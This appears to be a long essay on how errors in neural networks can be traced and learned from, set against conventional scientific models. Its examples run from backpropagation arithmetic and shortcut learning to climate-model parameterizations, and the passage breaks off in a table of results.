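In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) trained networks on configurations of the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet as a grid of "spins" that each point up or down. The networks were autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, and they had no built-in knowledge of physics. Two quantities are especially important in the theory of the Ising model. The magnetization is the average direction of the spins, and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins agree. The networks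 learned large-scale variables that matter in the theory, but either magnetization or energy dominated what they learned, depending on the number and width of the layers and on the learning rate (the size of the training steps).

Two patterns can have the same magnetization but different energies. On a four-by-four grid, suppose each pair of neighbours that agree lowers the energy by one unit and each pair that disagree raises it by one. If the left half points up and the right half down, the magnetization is zero and the energy is $-16$. A checkerboard also has zero magnetization, but its energy is $+24$. A network that kept only the magnetization could not distinguish the two patterns. Weinmann and Klopotek's result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find meaningful quantities inside networks, but it also shows that the dominant quantity can depend on choices unrelated to magnets. Physicists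 also already know the important variables of the Ising model, which makes them much easier to recognize than those of a poorly understood system.

Conventional models can also be underspecified, like the river models that match the same recorded flow with different parameters. Hydrologists may be able to rule some of them out by measuring rainfall or evaporation directly. But the engineer can tell the counting and difference networks apart only by comparing their outputs for new inputs, such as two switches stuck halfway. These *stress tests* can identify the better network only if someone thinks to try an input that reveals the difference.

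### Nobody proposed the weights

Unlike the geneticists' assumptions about chromosomes, a network's weights were not put into the model as claims about the target. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) argue that building machine learning models in science is mostly independent of "domain-theory", the knowledge of the discipline that uses the model. If they are right, there is usually no theoretical reason for a given weight to have one value rather than another, and so nothing that its value could contradict.

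A computer also fitted the 0.77 in the grade formula, but the researcher chose the form of the equation. She specified that the mathematics grade rises by a fixed amount for each point in Portuguese, so the coefficient had a meaning before it had a value. Choosing three layers and a ReLU does not give any particular weight a meaning in this way.

Studying how a weight came about might reveal what it is for. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard calls a network *training-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, how its parameters resulted from the training data. He distinguishes this from being *inference-opaque*, which means that they cannot explain, in general, why the network gives a certain output for a certain input.

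Søgaard proposes testing what causes each kind of opacity by adding one property of neural networks to a model that people can follow, such as a small decision tree, and seeing whether it becomes hard to follow. He concludes that size is enough to make a model inference-opaque, but nonlinearity and parameters without a predefined meaning are not. Training-opacity instead arises because training usually adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and the result can depend on the order of the batches. A model with two parameters can therefore be training-opaque even if anyone can see how it makes its predictions.

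Søgaard's conclusion about size seems to conflict with Kieval's view that size is not the main obstacle, but Søgaard is concerned with whether people can follow a network's computation, and Kieval with whether its parts have meaning. Anyone can follow the counting network from input to output, so it is not inference-opaque, but its weight of $-2$ does not stand for any quantity on the staircase. A regression with a million coefficients is inference-opaque, but its parts are meaningful. For tracing errors to claims about the target, having meaningful parts matters more than being able to follow the computation. Søgaard's analysis suggests approximating a large network with a small one, which might help people anticipate the large network's failures but would not give them any claims to revise.

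Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, look at the training process more broadly. By *learning opacity* they mean a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of the phenomena that result, such as whether training settles on a solution at all. They compare training with complex systems in nature and identify three sources of this opacity:

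- **Initial weights:** training starts from random weights, and the rule for drawing them can strongly affect the outcome.
- **Feedback:** each weight's next change depends on the current values of the other weights, which change in turn.
- **Training data:** the outcome depends on the examples and on their order.

A formula from population biology, $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$, shows how quickly small differences can grow. It calculates each generation's population from the last. After ten generations, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53, while 0.52 gives about 0.996.

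The evidence about networks is less clear. In one study that Stein and Raidl discuss, two rules for drawing the initial weights differed only in the parameters of a probability distribution, but for one activation function the test errors differed by up to 12%. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that this may not count as a small change, depending on the definition, because changing the rule affects all the weights at once. In another experiment, researchers imperceptibly changed a single training image, and the resulting network changed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images. This change was adversarial, meaning it was designed to affect the predictions, so random noise might not have as large an effect.

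Someone who trains a network can have the code, the data and the settings, and so a complete description of the process, whereas a meteorologist cannot measure the atmosphere perfectly. Stein and Raidl argue that even experts often cannot predict what a choice will do without running the training. This makes it hard to reason from an error back to its cause. The student with the pendulum could work out in advance what each possible mistake would do at 1 m, but someone who suspects a training choice usually has to train another network to find out what difference it makes.

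### What an error means on different views

Suppose a network that classifies photographs of moles misses a melanoma. Philosophers who disagree about whether networks represent their targets would look for the cause in different places.

Florian Boge is the most sceptical about the network's parts. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024), he notes that from a certain vantage point networks are nothing but functions with parameters fitted to data, and asks what could be special about them as scientific tools. He had earlier argued that networks are instruments whose interpretation comes entirely from what people take the inputs and outputs to mean. He compared them with the equation for a damped oscillation:

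$$\frac{d^2X}{dt^2} + \gamma\frac{dX}{dt} + \omega^2 X = 0$$

The parameter $\gamma$ describes friction if $X$ is the position of a mass on a spring, but its meaning changes if $X$ is instead the concentration of a chemical. When people give a network's inputs a new meaning, its outputs change meaning too, but its weights still have no meaning. On this view, the only claims that could be responsible for the missed melanoma are those people made, such as that the photograph shows the mole adequately or that the doctors labelled the training images correctly.

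One objection is that units in image networks often respond to recognizable things, such as edges or hues. Boge replies that models are tools of conscious agents, so an "internal model" that no scientist constructed is only a metaphor. Interpreting a network may still suggest new models to scientists. Boge's reply therefore leaves room for learning from errors, because an explicit model that scientists build from what they find in the network can fail in ways they can trace.

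Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes internal models more literally. He argues that a system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is connected to the target by stable principles and supports reliable predictions. He thinks networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "symbolically misaligned" with the target. If he is right, the missed melanoma might come from a flaw in a real internal model, but people would still have to translate that flaw into medical terms before they could learn anything about skin from it.

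Sullivan's comparison with toy models provides the longest list of possible sources of error. She finds idealizations at every stage of machine learning, from the design of the network to its use on new cases. One melanoma classifier she discusses requires images of 299 by 299 pixels, so its developers had to resize the original photographs. A network may also rely on something that merely accompanies cancer, or be used on patients unlike those in its training data. On her account, an opaque model fails to provide understanding when one of its idealizations fails.

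Retraining the network comes closest to how scientists diagnose conventional models, because people can vary the idealizations. For example, they could train the network on larger images and see whether it recognizes the melanoma. But retraining also changes every weight, and the new network might give a different answer because it started from different random weights. To separate the effect of image size from chance, they would need to train several networks at each size and compare the results.

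In 2023, Duede compared networks with highly idealized models, which put him close to Sullivan. In the March 2025 revision of the same paper, he argues instead that there is no good reason to believe that networks encode "locally semantically decomposable" representations, meaning ones that divide into parts with their own stable meanings. He holds that a network's capacity to represent is "largely global". On this view, the missed melanoma would be evidence against the relation between images and diagnoses that the network as a whole expresses. Doctors could learn that this relation is wrong for certain moles, but they would have no reason to expect a corresponding false part inside the network.

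Kieval doubts that a generic network represents its target even in this global sense. When scientists use one, they infer that a result the network has calculated holds in the world. They have more to examine in a conventional model when such an inference fails. Kieval draws on a list by Khalifa and colleagues of what scientists need to justify the inference. They must derive the result correctly, interpret the model's elements in light of what they know about the target, show that these elements are relevant to the question, justify their measurements, and have no evidence that undermines the conclusion. A generic network may calculate the result correctly, but nobody has interpreted its elements. Kieval thinks that a design based on theory could supply some of the missing meaning.

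The disagreement between Sullivan and Kieval matters most when an analyst finds something inside the network. Suppose she discovers that it missed the melanoma because the photograph had no ruler in it, and doctors had usually placed one beside suspicious moles in the training images. This explains the error and lets her repair the network and predict similar failures. For Sullivan, she would still need to map the ruler's role in the network onto a claim about the target, skin cancer. Kieval warns that such methods mainly explain the network's activity. In this case, the discovery is about how doctors take photographs and teaches her nothing new about skin cancer.

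## What backpropagation does with an error

Ananthaswamy's *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?* describes how training traces a model's error to its weights. An algorithm apportions blame to each parameter, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error. The calculation is exact, but it answers a different question from the one the student asked about her pendulum.

### Credit assignment

A chess program that loses a game has made many decisions, and the loss alone does not show which of them were bad. Working out how much each part of a system contributed to a result is the *credit assignment problem*. It is fairly easy in a single-layer network because each weight connects an input directly to the output. If the output is too low, raising the weights on positive inputs will increase it. Hidden units make the problem harder because the training data contain the desired outputs but no desired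 activations for the units in between.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes backpropagation, which calculates how fast the loss would change if each weight alone increased a little. It gets all these derivatives from two passes through the network. The forward pass calculates the activations from input to output. The backward pass starts from the loss and works back towards the input, using the chain rule to multiply the rates of change along the way. Estimating the derivatives by nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network would require a million runs for a million weights.

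The smallest useful example has two weights and one hidden unit with no activation function. The hidden unit computes $h = w_1x$ and the output is $f = w_2h$, so

$$f = w_1 w_2 x, \qquad \text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}(f-3)^2$$

for a target of 3. Let $x = 1$, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The forward pass gives $h = 2$ and $f = 2$, which is too low by 1. In the backward pass, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is $f - 3 = -1$. Multiplying by $h$ gives the derivative for $w_2$, which is $-2$. Multiplying instead by $w_2$ and then by $x$ gives the derivative for $w_1$, which is $-1$. These derivatives are the *gradients* of the two weights. Both are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the loss.

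*Gradient descent* then moves each weight against its gradient, here by 0.1 times the gradient's size. The new weights are 2.1 and 1.2, and the output rises to 2.52. The second weight moved twice as far as the first, so it apparently contributed twice as much to the error.

### The same error with different blame

Because of the rescaling symmetry, many other pairs of weights compute the same function, $f = 2x$, and make the same error. The table shows one step of the same size from each of four such pairs.

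| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Gradient of $w_1$ | Gradient of $w_2$ | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −4 | 3.65 |
| 20 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −20 | 42.02 |

In the second row, the gradients have swapped, so the first weight now gets most of the blame. In the last row, the correction turns an error of 1 into an error of 39. The function and its error are the same in every row, but how the blame is divided depends on how the function is written.

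*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, explains that in neural networks generally, equivalent settings of the weights have the same loss but different gradients, and that gradient descent may follow different paths from them. Some researchers use this to speed up training by moving to an equivalent setting from which it will go faster. The move changes the gradients but not the function the network computes, so the gradients can't be identifying a faulty part. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) uses the symmetry to test a measurement by moving between equivalent settings, which keeps the learned function fixed, and checking whether the measurement stays the same. The blame on $w_1$ fails this test, since it ranges from 0.1 to 2 in the table.

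The derivative of the loss with respect to the function's slope, $w_1w_2$, is, however, $-1$ in every row. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) reaches a similar result for the natural gradient, a version of the gradient that accounts for how the weights affect the model. Its values for individual parameters can depend on how the model is written down, but its effect on the model does not. In the example, the derivative of $-1$ shows only that the slope is too small, which was already clear from an output of 2 and a target of 3.

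Conventional parameters also have gradients, which are no better for finding the cause of an error. Suppose a computer corrected the student's pendulum formula by gradient descent, changing both $L$ and $g$ in many small steps until the formula matched her first result. If the program stores the length in metres, it ends with a length of 0.27 m and leaves $g$ at 9.81 m/s², which happens to be right. If it stores the length in centimetres, it ends with 25.2 cm and a $g$ of 9.17 m/s². Both pairs fit the first result equally well, but with the second pair of corrections the formula predicts 41.5 seconds for twenty swings of the 1 m pendulum, and she observed 40.52.

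Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show that the dependence on units disappears if one keeps track of a *metric*, a rule for measuring the distance between two settings of the parameters, and converts it along with the parameters. But someone has to choose the metric first. For the pendulum, this means deciding how many centimetres of length count as much as a change of 1 m/s² in $g$. The student could base this on how unsure she is of each value, much as the Bayesian calculation did, but nobody has such background knowledge about a weight in a neural network.

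### What training rewards

Gradients can still produce structure that people recognize. In one experiment, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the relatives who fit. After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, it got the other four right. Although the input had a separate unit for each person and didn't show where anyone belonged in the tree, one hidden unit came to distinguish the English from the Italians, another encoded the generation and a third the branch of the family.

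This is evidence that training can produce meaningful representations, at least in a small network and a domain whose structure the researchers already knew. They also made the weights easier to interpret by shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each change. A weight then stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it back up, so its final size, they write, "indicates its usefulness in reducing the error". Encoding a person's generation is useful because generation is a real property that helps determine who is whose aunt, but encoding an accident of the training data can be just as useful for reducing the error.

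### Shortcuts and forgetting

Suppose a network has to recognize boats in photographs, and every boat in the training data is on water. The network has two inputs. The first, $x_1$, measures the shape of a hull and is 1 for a boat. The second, $x_2$, measures water and is 3 for these photographs, because water fills more of the picture. Photographs without boats show neither. The output should be 1 for a boat and 0 otherwise:

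$$f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Each correction is three times as large for the water weight as for the hull weight, so if both start at zero, gradient descent ends with $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. The training error is then zero, because a boat on water gives $0.1 + 0.9 = 1$. But a boat on a trailer gives only 0.1, and an empty lake gives 0.9. The network has learned a *shortcut*, a regularity that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what people wanted it to use. Networks can also learn shortcuts from medical images.

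Every step that reduced the error also strengthened the shortcut, so a researcher could not detect the problem by watching the error fall. She could detect it here by reading the two weights, because people gave both inputs a meaning and each weight acts directly on the output. In a deep network, she would need another way to discover how the water affects the output.

For the same reason, high accuracy is weak evidence about how a network works. Networks recognize objects in images about as well as people do, or better, and many researchers infer that they do it in a similar way. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues find the evidence for this similarity remarkably weak. In Mayo's terms, accuracy on ordinary photographs is not a severe test of the similarity, because a network that relied on the water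 could pass it too.

Suppose someone corrects the mistake about the empty lake by training the boat network on that photograph alone. The hull input is zero, so $w_1$ does not change, and $w_2$ falls to zero. The network now correctly outputs 0 for the lake, but it outputs only 0.1 for a boat on water, so it misses every boat it used to recognize. This is an example of *forgetting*, in which a correction for one case damages the network's performance on others because they depend on the same weights.

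Training on the lake and the old photographs together solves both problems. The only weights that fit them all are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, which also give the right answer for the boat on the trailer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams added up the gradients over all their training cases before changing any weight. Training on all cases together protects old ones only if they are still in the data. A change to one training case can still affect the predictions for many others, as in the altered-image experiment that Stein and Raidl discuss.

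The successful repair depended on someone finding a photograph of an empty lake and knowing that it contained no boat. The gradients then determined how to adjust the network's weights. The knowledge that boats and water can occur separately came from the person who chose the photograph, not from the gradients.

### Training as falsification

*A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) treats training as more than curve fitting and compares it with Karl Popper's account of science. Popper argued that no number of observations can prove a universal hypothesis such as "all ravens are black", but a single white raven can refute it. He concluded that scientists should reject hypotheses that fail and replace them with the simplest ones that fit the evidence. The paper relies mainly on a later version by Imre Lakatos, in which scientists reject a hypothesis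 only when they have a better one.

On their account, each setting of the weights is a *prediction rule*, which amounts to a large collection of universal claims: any student with these attributes gets this grade. If $h_k$ is the rule after $k$ steps, and $R(h)$ is a rule's average loss over the training data, then training falsifies the old rule if and only if

$$R(h_{k+1}) < R(h_k)$$

They draw four parallels with science:

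- **Background knowledge:** the network's design stays fixed during training, much as astronomers take the theory of the telescope for granted while they observe.
- **Rejection:** a rule gives way to another that fits the evidence better.
- **Reproducible effects:** Popper required more than one odd observation to refute a theory, and an average over all the data limits the influence of a few bad examples.
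- **Simplicity:** gradient descent tends to arrive at small weights, which Buchholz and Raidl interpret as a preference for simple rules.

The second parallel describes a comparison that the basic algorithm does not make. The update rule of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams changes each weight in proportion to its gradient and keeps the result, without checking whether the new weights do better. The loss will normally fall anyway if the steps are small enough and the gradients come from all the data. It may not fall with larger steps, as the last row of the table shows, or when the gradient is estimated from a small batch of examples, as it usually is in modern training. The account fits better when people save several versions of a network and keep the one that does best on held-out data.

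The parallel with simplicity is also loose. The weights 2 and 1 are smaller overall than 20 and 0.1, but both pairs express the same prediction rule, so weight size alone cannot measure how simple a rule is. Buchholz and Raidl acknowledge that researchers disagree about which kind of simplicity training favors, but their argument depends only on training favoring some kind.

Averaging has another drawback that matters more for learning from errors. Suppose one rule is off by 2 points for each of ten students, and another is off by 1 point for nine of them and by 5 for the tenth. The mean squared error is 4 for the first rule and 3.4 for the second, so training selects the second, even though its prediction for the tenth student is much worse. That is the right choice if the tenth grade is a typing mistake. But if the grade is correct, it may be the most informative case in the data, as Mercury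 was among the planets, and training has fit it worse in order to fit the others slightly better.

Buchholz and Raidl acknowledge other differences between science and training. Scientists look for new evidence and design tests to make a hypothesis fail, whereas training automatically goes through the same data repeatedly. Training also rejects rules for being inaccurate on average, not for being false. They suggest that machine learning could borrow from Popper by continually confronting networks with new and difficult data, as the photograph of the empty lake did.

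On their account, training is a way of learning from error because the evidence eliminates prediction rules that fit badly. But it eliminates each rule as a whole, so Duhem's problem remains. Training changes the weights but not the other possible sources of error, such as the network's design and the accuracy of the data. This helps repair the network's behaviour. It can also bring the network as a whole closer to the true relation between students' attributes and their grades, which is knowledge about the target in the holistic sense. However, it does little to help predict where else the network will fail, because the average loss does not show which cases contribute to it.

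### Error as a quantity to be minimized

The meaning of "error" has changed. In *Loss*, Campolo (2025) compares two statistical notions of error. The first comes largely from astronomy, where repeated measurements of the same thing gave different results. An error was the distance between a measurement and the unknown true value. Around 1800, Adrien-Marie Legendre proposed choosing an equation's coefficients to minimize the sum of the squared errors, and Carl Friedrich Gauss and Pierre-Simon Laplace connected this method with probability theory.

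The second notion of error developed with computers that learn. Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced an early neural network called the perceptron in 1958, redefined error as the difference between the obtained and desired responses. He also sketched a "back-propagating error correction procedure", which used errors at the output to make random changes to connections further back. In this sense, the correct answer is known in advance and the problem is to make the machine produce it. In a shorter essay, *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI*, Campolo recalls that his historical sources mostly treated error as an engineering problem, "a quantity to be minimized".

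People can still learn from errors when they minimize them. Legendre minimized squared errors too, and the same method can produce the 0.77 in the grade formula. The older approach did not trace each error to its cause either. Campolo notes that astronomers needed to know very little about the sources of their errors, because the errors tended to cancel out. The older approach differed in what people knew beforehand. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory whom Campolo discusses, contrasted problems in which the investigator knows the form of the law and has to find only a few parameters with problems in which the investigator lacks that knowledge. If the form is known, an error that remains after fitting can count against the law, as Mercury's orbit did against Newton's. Otherwise, the error is usually a reason to try a larger network, more data or longer training.

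Rosenblatt's definition also assumes that the desired output is correct. Suppose a clerk enters a student's grade as 4 instead of 14, and the network predicts 14. Training treats this as an error of ten points and changes the weights to bring the prediction closer to 4. An astronomer who found such a discrepancy would check the record. People who train networks can do the same, but they can't tell from the gradient whether the prediction or the label is wrong.

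Campolo concludes that machine learning has brought a "politics of tasks", in which people use errors to refine the behaviour they want, and that error rates reflect which tasks people value as much as what machines can do. This describes the aim of repair well, and it adds that a repair is only as good as the standard used to measure the error. A network that reproduces a lenient school's grades exactly has an error of zero, even if those grades are a poor measure of mathematical skill.

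## Climate models with physical parameters and with neural networks

Climate modelers have built the same components from physical formulas and from neural networks, which allows a direct comparison of how people find errors in each. A global climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, often about 100 km wide, and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Most clouds are much smaller than a box, so the model needs *parameterizations*, components that estimate the effect of processes too small for the grid. A conventional parameterization consists of physical formulas that contain several parameters.

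### A cloud scheme with four adjustable numbers

The climate model ICON has a component that estimates cloud cover. Its inputs are the air pressure, the pressure at the surface and the relative humidity $RH$, which is the moisture in the air as a fraction of the most it can hold. Its output is the fraction of the box that clouds cover. Below a critical humidity $RH_c$ there are no clouds, and at a higher humidity $RH_s$ they cover the whole box. In between, the cover is

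$$C = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{RH_s - RH}{RH_s - RH_c}}$$

If the critical humidity is 0.8 and full cloud cover occurs at 1, a box with a humidity of 0.95 is half cloudy. The critical humidity varies with height. *Deep Learning Based Cloud Cover Parameterization for ICON* (Grundner, 2021) lists the four numbers that modelers can adjust: the humidity for full cover, the critical humidity at the surface, the critical humidity high up, and a shape factor for the transition between the two critical humidities.

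Suppose clouds actually cover only 30% of the boxes with a humidity of 0.95. Raising the critical humidity to about 0.90 would remove the error. The model would then predict no clouds at a humidity of 0.85, where the old value gives 13% cover, so a modeler can test the new value on other boxes, much as the student tested her corrected length.

Grundner notes that the real atmosphere seems to have no clear critical humidity. At a relative humidity of 80%, within a certain range of heights, almost any amount of cloud can be about equally likely. Modelers also adjust the four numbers mainly to balance the energy entering and leaving at the top of the atmosphere, so a fitted value may differ from the humidity at which clouds form.

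*Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (Beucler, Grundner and colleagues, 2024) compares this scheme with a neural network that does the same job. The data came from simulations with a grid of about 2.5 km, averaged over boxes of about 80 km. This version of the conventional scheme has eight adjustable parameters, four for land and four for sea. Even after re-tuning on the new data, its typical error was as large as 25 percentage points of cloud cover. The network's typical error was 8.5 points, but nobody can identify a critical humidity among its 9,345 parameters.

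Convection, the rising of warm air and sinking of cold air, is harder to parameterize. The parameterization takes the temperature and humidity at each height in a column of boxes and calculates how fast convection heats and moistens the air there. A conventional one needs a *closure assumption*, a claim about how convection, which the model doesn't calculate directly, depends on quantities that it does. *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* (Kawamleh, 2021) gives the example of a common assumption that cumulus convection occurs only in air that is "conditionally unstable", which roughly means that saturated air, once rising, keeps rising. Researchers could test this assumption by observation, without running a climate model. A 1979 study found less convection where instability was greater, which reduced confidence in models that relied on the assumption.

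### Can anyone blame one module?

In 2010, the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that climate scientists cannot determine how much each submodel contributes to a model's successes and failures, which is Duhem's problem within a single computer program. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, explains their reasons. The submodels interact at every step of a simulation, so the output is not a sum of separate results. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity". Programmers also add *kludges*, untidy fixes that improve the current model but whose reliability is unknown. Later components depend on earlier ones, including kludges, so early choices are hard to undo.

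Tuning adds to the difficulty. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that parameterization, tuning and kludging are to some extent inevitable in complex simulations, and that all three erode modularity. Suppose clouds cover 60% of a stretch of ocean and reflect 50% of the sunlight that hits them, so they reflect 30% of all the sunlight. A model has clouds over only 50% of the ocean, but its modelers have tuned the clouds' reflectivity up to 60%, so it also reflects 30%. Someone then installs a better cloud scheme, which gives the correct cover of 60%. Because the reflectivity is still 60%, the model now reflects 36%, and the new scheme appears to be at fault even though it removed an error.

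Grundner reports that ICON, for example, produces too few low clouds and that modelers have calibrated other parameters to compensate. A more accurate cloud scheme would therefore most likely require them to recalibrate the rest of the model.

Modelers can separate the effects of cloud cover and reflectivity in the example by evaluating the process itself, checking the model's cloud cover against satellite images as well as checking the reflected sunlight. They can also run a *perturbed-parameter ensemble*, which is one model run many times with different values for its uncertain parameters. This would show that a cover of 50% with a reflectivity of 0.6 fits the sunlight as well as 60% with 0.5 or 75% with 0.4. Modelers can't tell from the ensemble which pair is correct, but they can use it to identify which measurement they need to find out.

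Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research traced an error through a full climate model. When they gave the model new emissions data, its surface temperatures came out too high. They ran it nearly 300 times with different configurations and concluded that the components that produce clouds were the main cause, because cloud formation depends on aerosols, the small particles in the air. Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that we still don't know exactly how much of the error those components caused. O'Loughlin replies that this answer would rule out any diagnosis in principle, which would make it pointless to look at evidence from practice, as Lenhard and Winsberg do. They also admit that scientists had traced some errors. Their examples of failure come from projects that compare dozens of models from different institutions, and O'Loughlin thinks the difficulty there has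 more to do with the number of models and how widely knowledge of them is scattered than with the complexity of any one model.

A harder case concerns *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide. Several recent models gave values outside the range supported by earlier work. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) describes how scientists replaced parameterizations one at a time and concluded that the new treatment of clouds was the likely cause. But the new treatment was more realistic than the old one, and the paper raises the possibility that changing it back works only because something elsewhere compensates. In the ocean example, too, swapping the cloud scheme would make the error appear and disappear, although the fault lies in the reflectivity. Replacing components one at a time shows which ones affect the result, but finding out which is wrong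 requires checking them against separate evidence.

Such checks have been productive. In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could not say whether changes in clouds would add to global warming or reduce it. By its fifth report, it judged that they would likely add to it. Kawamleh, following a 2017 review by Zelinka and colleagues, credits this progress to high-resolution models that represented the processes in low clouds directly. Lenhard and Winsberg seem right that scientists can learn little about a climate model's parts from its overall performance, but there are other ways to examine the parts.

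### The 2018 network and its failure

Models that simulate individual storms need too much computing power to run over the whole globe for decades. In 2018, Stephan Rasp, Michael Pritchard and Pierre Gentine tried to get the benefits with less computing power by training a neural network to imitate one. Their training model simulated a planet covered in ocean, and each column of its global grid contained a small model that represented deep clouds directly. The network had nine layers and learned from about 140 million examples, roughly a year of simulated weather. They then put the network into a global model in place of the usual parameterization and ran simulations of 5 and 50 years. According to Kawamleh, this hybrid ran stably, reproduced important aspects of the training model's average climate and variability, and effectively conserved energy.

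The network failed when Rasp and his co-authors made the sea surface 4 °C warmer. The band of heavy rain near the equator became less distinct, unrealistic patterns appeared in the lower atmosphere, and temperatures in the stratosphere were badly wrong. The researchers concluded that the network could not handle temperatures above those in its training data, and attributed this to overfitting.

Kawamleh thinks the more basic cause is that the network reproduced the relation between inputs and outputs in one dataset without learning the physical relations that produced it. Modelers can usually make a model more reliable in new conditions by improving how it represents a process, or by checking that representation against observations. They can do neither with a network that represents no processes, so they can only check how well its output fits the data.

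Kawamleh considers a match with observations a weak check here. Modelers had already tuned parts of the training model to observations, such as its treatment of cloud droplets, and then trained the network to fit the tuned model's output. A good match could mean that the network had learned something general about convection, but tuning and training would produce a good match even if it hadn't. She lists four studies in which machine-learning parameterizations failed to generalize, and concludes that representing processes adds reliability that nothing else can replace.

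The four failures are inconclusive, because overly narrow training data could also explain them. One of the studies used a *random forest*, which handles an unfamiliar input by returning the outputs of the closest training examples. The forest did poorly in the tropics of a climate 6.5 °C warmer, which would be inevitable if conditions there were far outside its training data.

Cases where the climate changes but a network's inputs hardly do help separate the explanations. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) mentions two. One network estimated how small ocean currents transfer momentum, and another classified thunderstorms. Both generalized well to a warmer climate, though neither had a physical account of its process built in. Both relied heavily on velocities, whose distribution changed only slightly with warming. That may not fully explain the results,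 since the researchers who trained the thunderstorm network partly credited two standard techniques against overfitting. Still, the two cases count against the view that a network must fail in a new climate unless it represents the process.

Adding correct physics does not guarantee success either. Beucler and some of the same colleagues had earlier modified a network like the 2018 one to obey conservation laws almost exactly, but it still made large errors in the warmer climate.

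### Changing the inputs

Air can hold roughly 7% more moisture for each degree Celsius it warms. Suppose that air in one climate can hold 20 grams of water vapour per kilogram, and that heavy rain starts when the air is 80% full. A network that receives humidity in grams per kilogram could learn that heavy rain starts at 16 grams. In a climate 8 °C warmer, the air can hold about 34 grams, and heavy rain starts at about 27. The network would predict heavy rain at 20 grams, when the air is less than 60% full. If its input were relative humidity, which measures how full the air is, it could learn a threshold of 0.8, which is right in both climates.

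Beucler and colleagues tested this idea with three changes to the inputs of a convection network:

- They replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity.
- They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume, which measures how strongly air from near the surface would be pushed upwards at each height.
- They rescaled the heat carried up by evaporation, using how far the air near the surface is from saturation, so that what remains depends mostly on the wind.

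Networks trained on a simulated ocean planet were tested on one with a surface 8 °C warmer. With the original inputs, their mean squared error in the warm tropics was about ten times as large as in the cold climate. Switching to relative humidity alone cut the error by a factor of five to ten. With all three input changes, the error came within about 25% of that of a network trained in the warm climate.

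The researchers diagnosed the error by comparing how each input was distributed in the cold and warm climates, and found that humidity differed most. They needed to know enough physics to choose a replacement for it, but they didn't need to interpret any weights.

Even so, testing the suspected inputs one at a time misled them at first. When they changed only the temperature input, the network seemed to generalize worse. When they changed humidity as well, the temperature change helped. They therefore began with the input that mattered most and added the others in order. Inputs to a network can interact much like modules in a climate model, so a repair can look harmful when it is made without another.

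Kawamleh could reply that plume buoyancy indirectly represents convection, and that the network improved because it gained this representation. That is a fair reply, but it makes her claim much weaker. The new inputs describe how close the air is to saturation and how readily it would rise, and the network still has to learn what convection then does. If that counts as representing convection, neural parameterizations can represent it too, to different degrees.

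The range of the training data is only part of the problem. Beucler and colleagues also trained networks on the cold and warm climates together, so that neither was unfamiliar, and the transformed inputs still gave smaller errors in about 95% of cases. The model's flexibility also matters. With the original inputs, a simple linear regression fitted its training data less well than a network but generalized better. Unfamiliar inputs therefore seem to be the main cause of the failure in the warmer climate, and a very flexible model with badly chosen inputs makes it worse.

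These tests were limited in that the researchers set the surface temperatures themselves and compared the networks' outputs with stored data, without putting the networks back into a climate model. The rescaled evaporation worked less well over land, and moving from the ocean planet to one with continents remained difficult.

### Letting a network find the inputs

Choosing such inputs by hand takes expertise and a lot of trial and error. *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) automates the search. An *encoder* turns the temperature and moisture at each height into three new numbers. A second network uses two of them to predict the effects of rain, clouds and convection. It doesn't receive the third, which holds information that differs between climates.

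Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = (1-\lambda_p-\lambda_E)\,L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda_p\,L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda_E\,\text{EMD}$$

EMD stands for "Earth Mover's Distance", which measures how far, on average, the values from one climate would have to move to match those from the other. For the values 1, 2 and 3 in one climate and 2, 3 and 4 in the other, it is 1. Minimizing it pushes the encoder to produce numbers with the same distribution in both climates. An encoder that always output zero would also have a distance of zero, so the reconstruction loss requires that a decoder can recover the original inputs from the encoder's output. The system is given inputs from both the present climate and the one 4 °C warmer, but the prediction loss uses correct answers only from the present climate.

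The table gives the average $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that each network accounts for. A perfect prediction would score 1.

| Inputs to the predictor | Present climate | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Original temperature and moisture | 0.72 | 0.26 |
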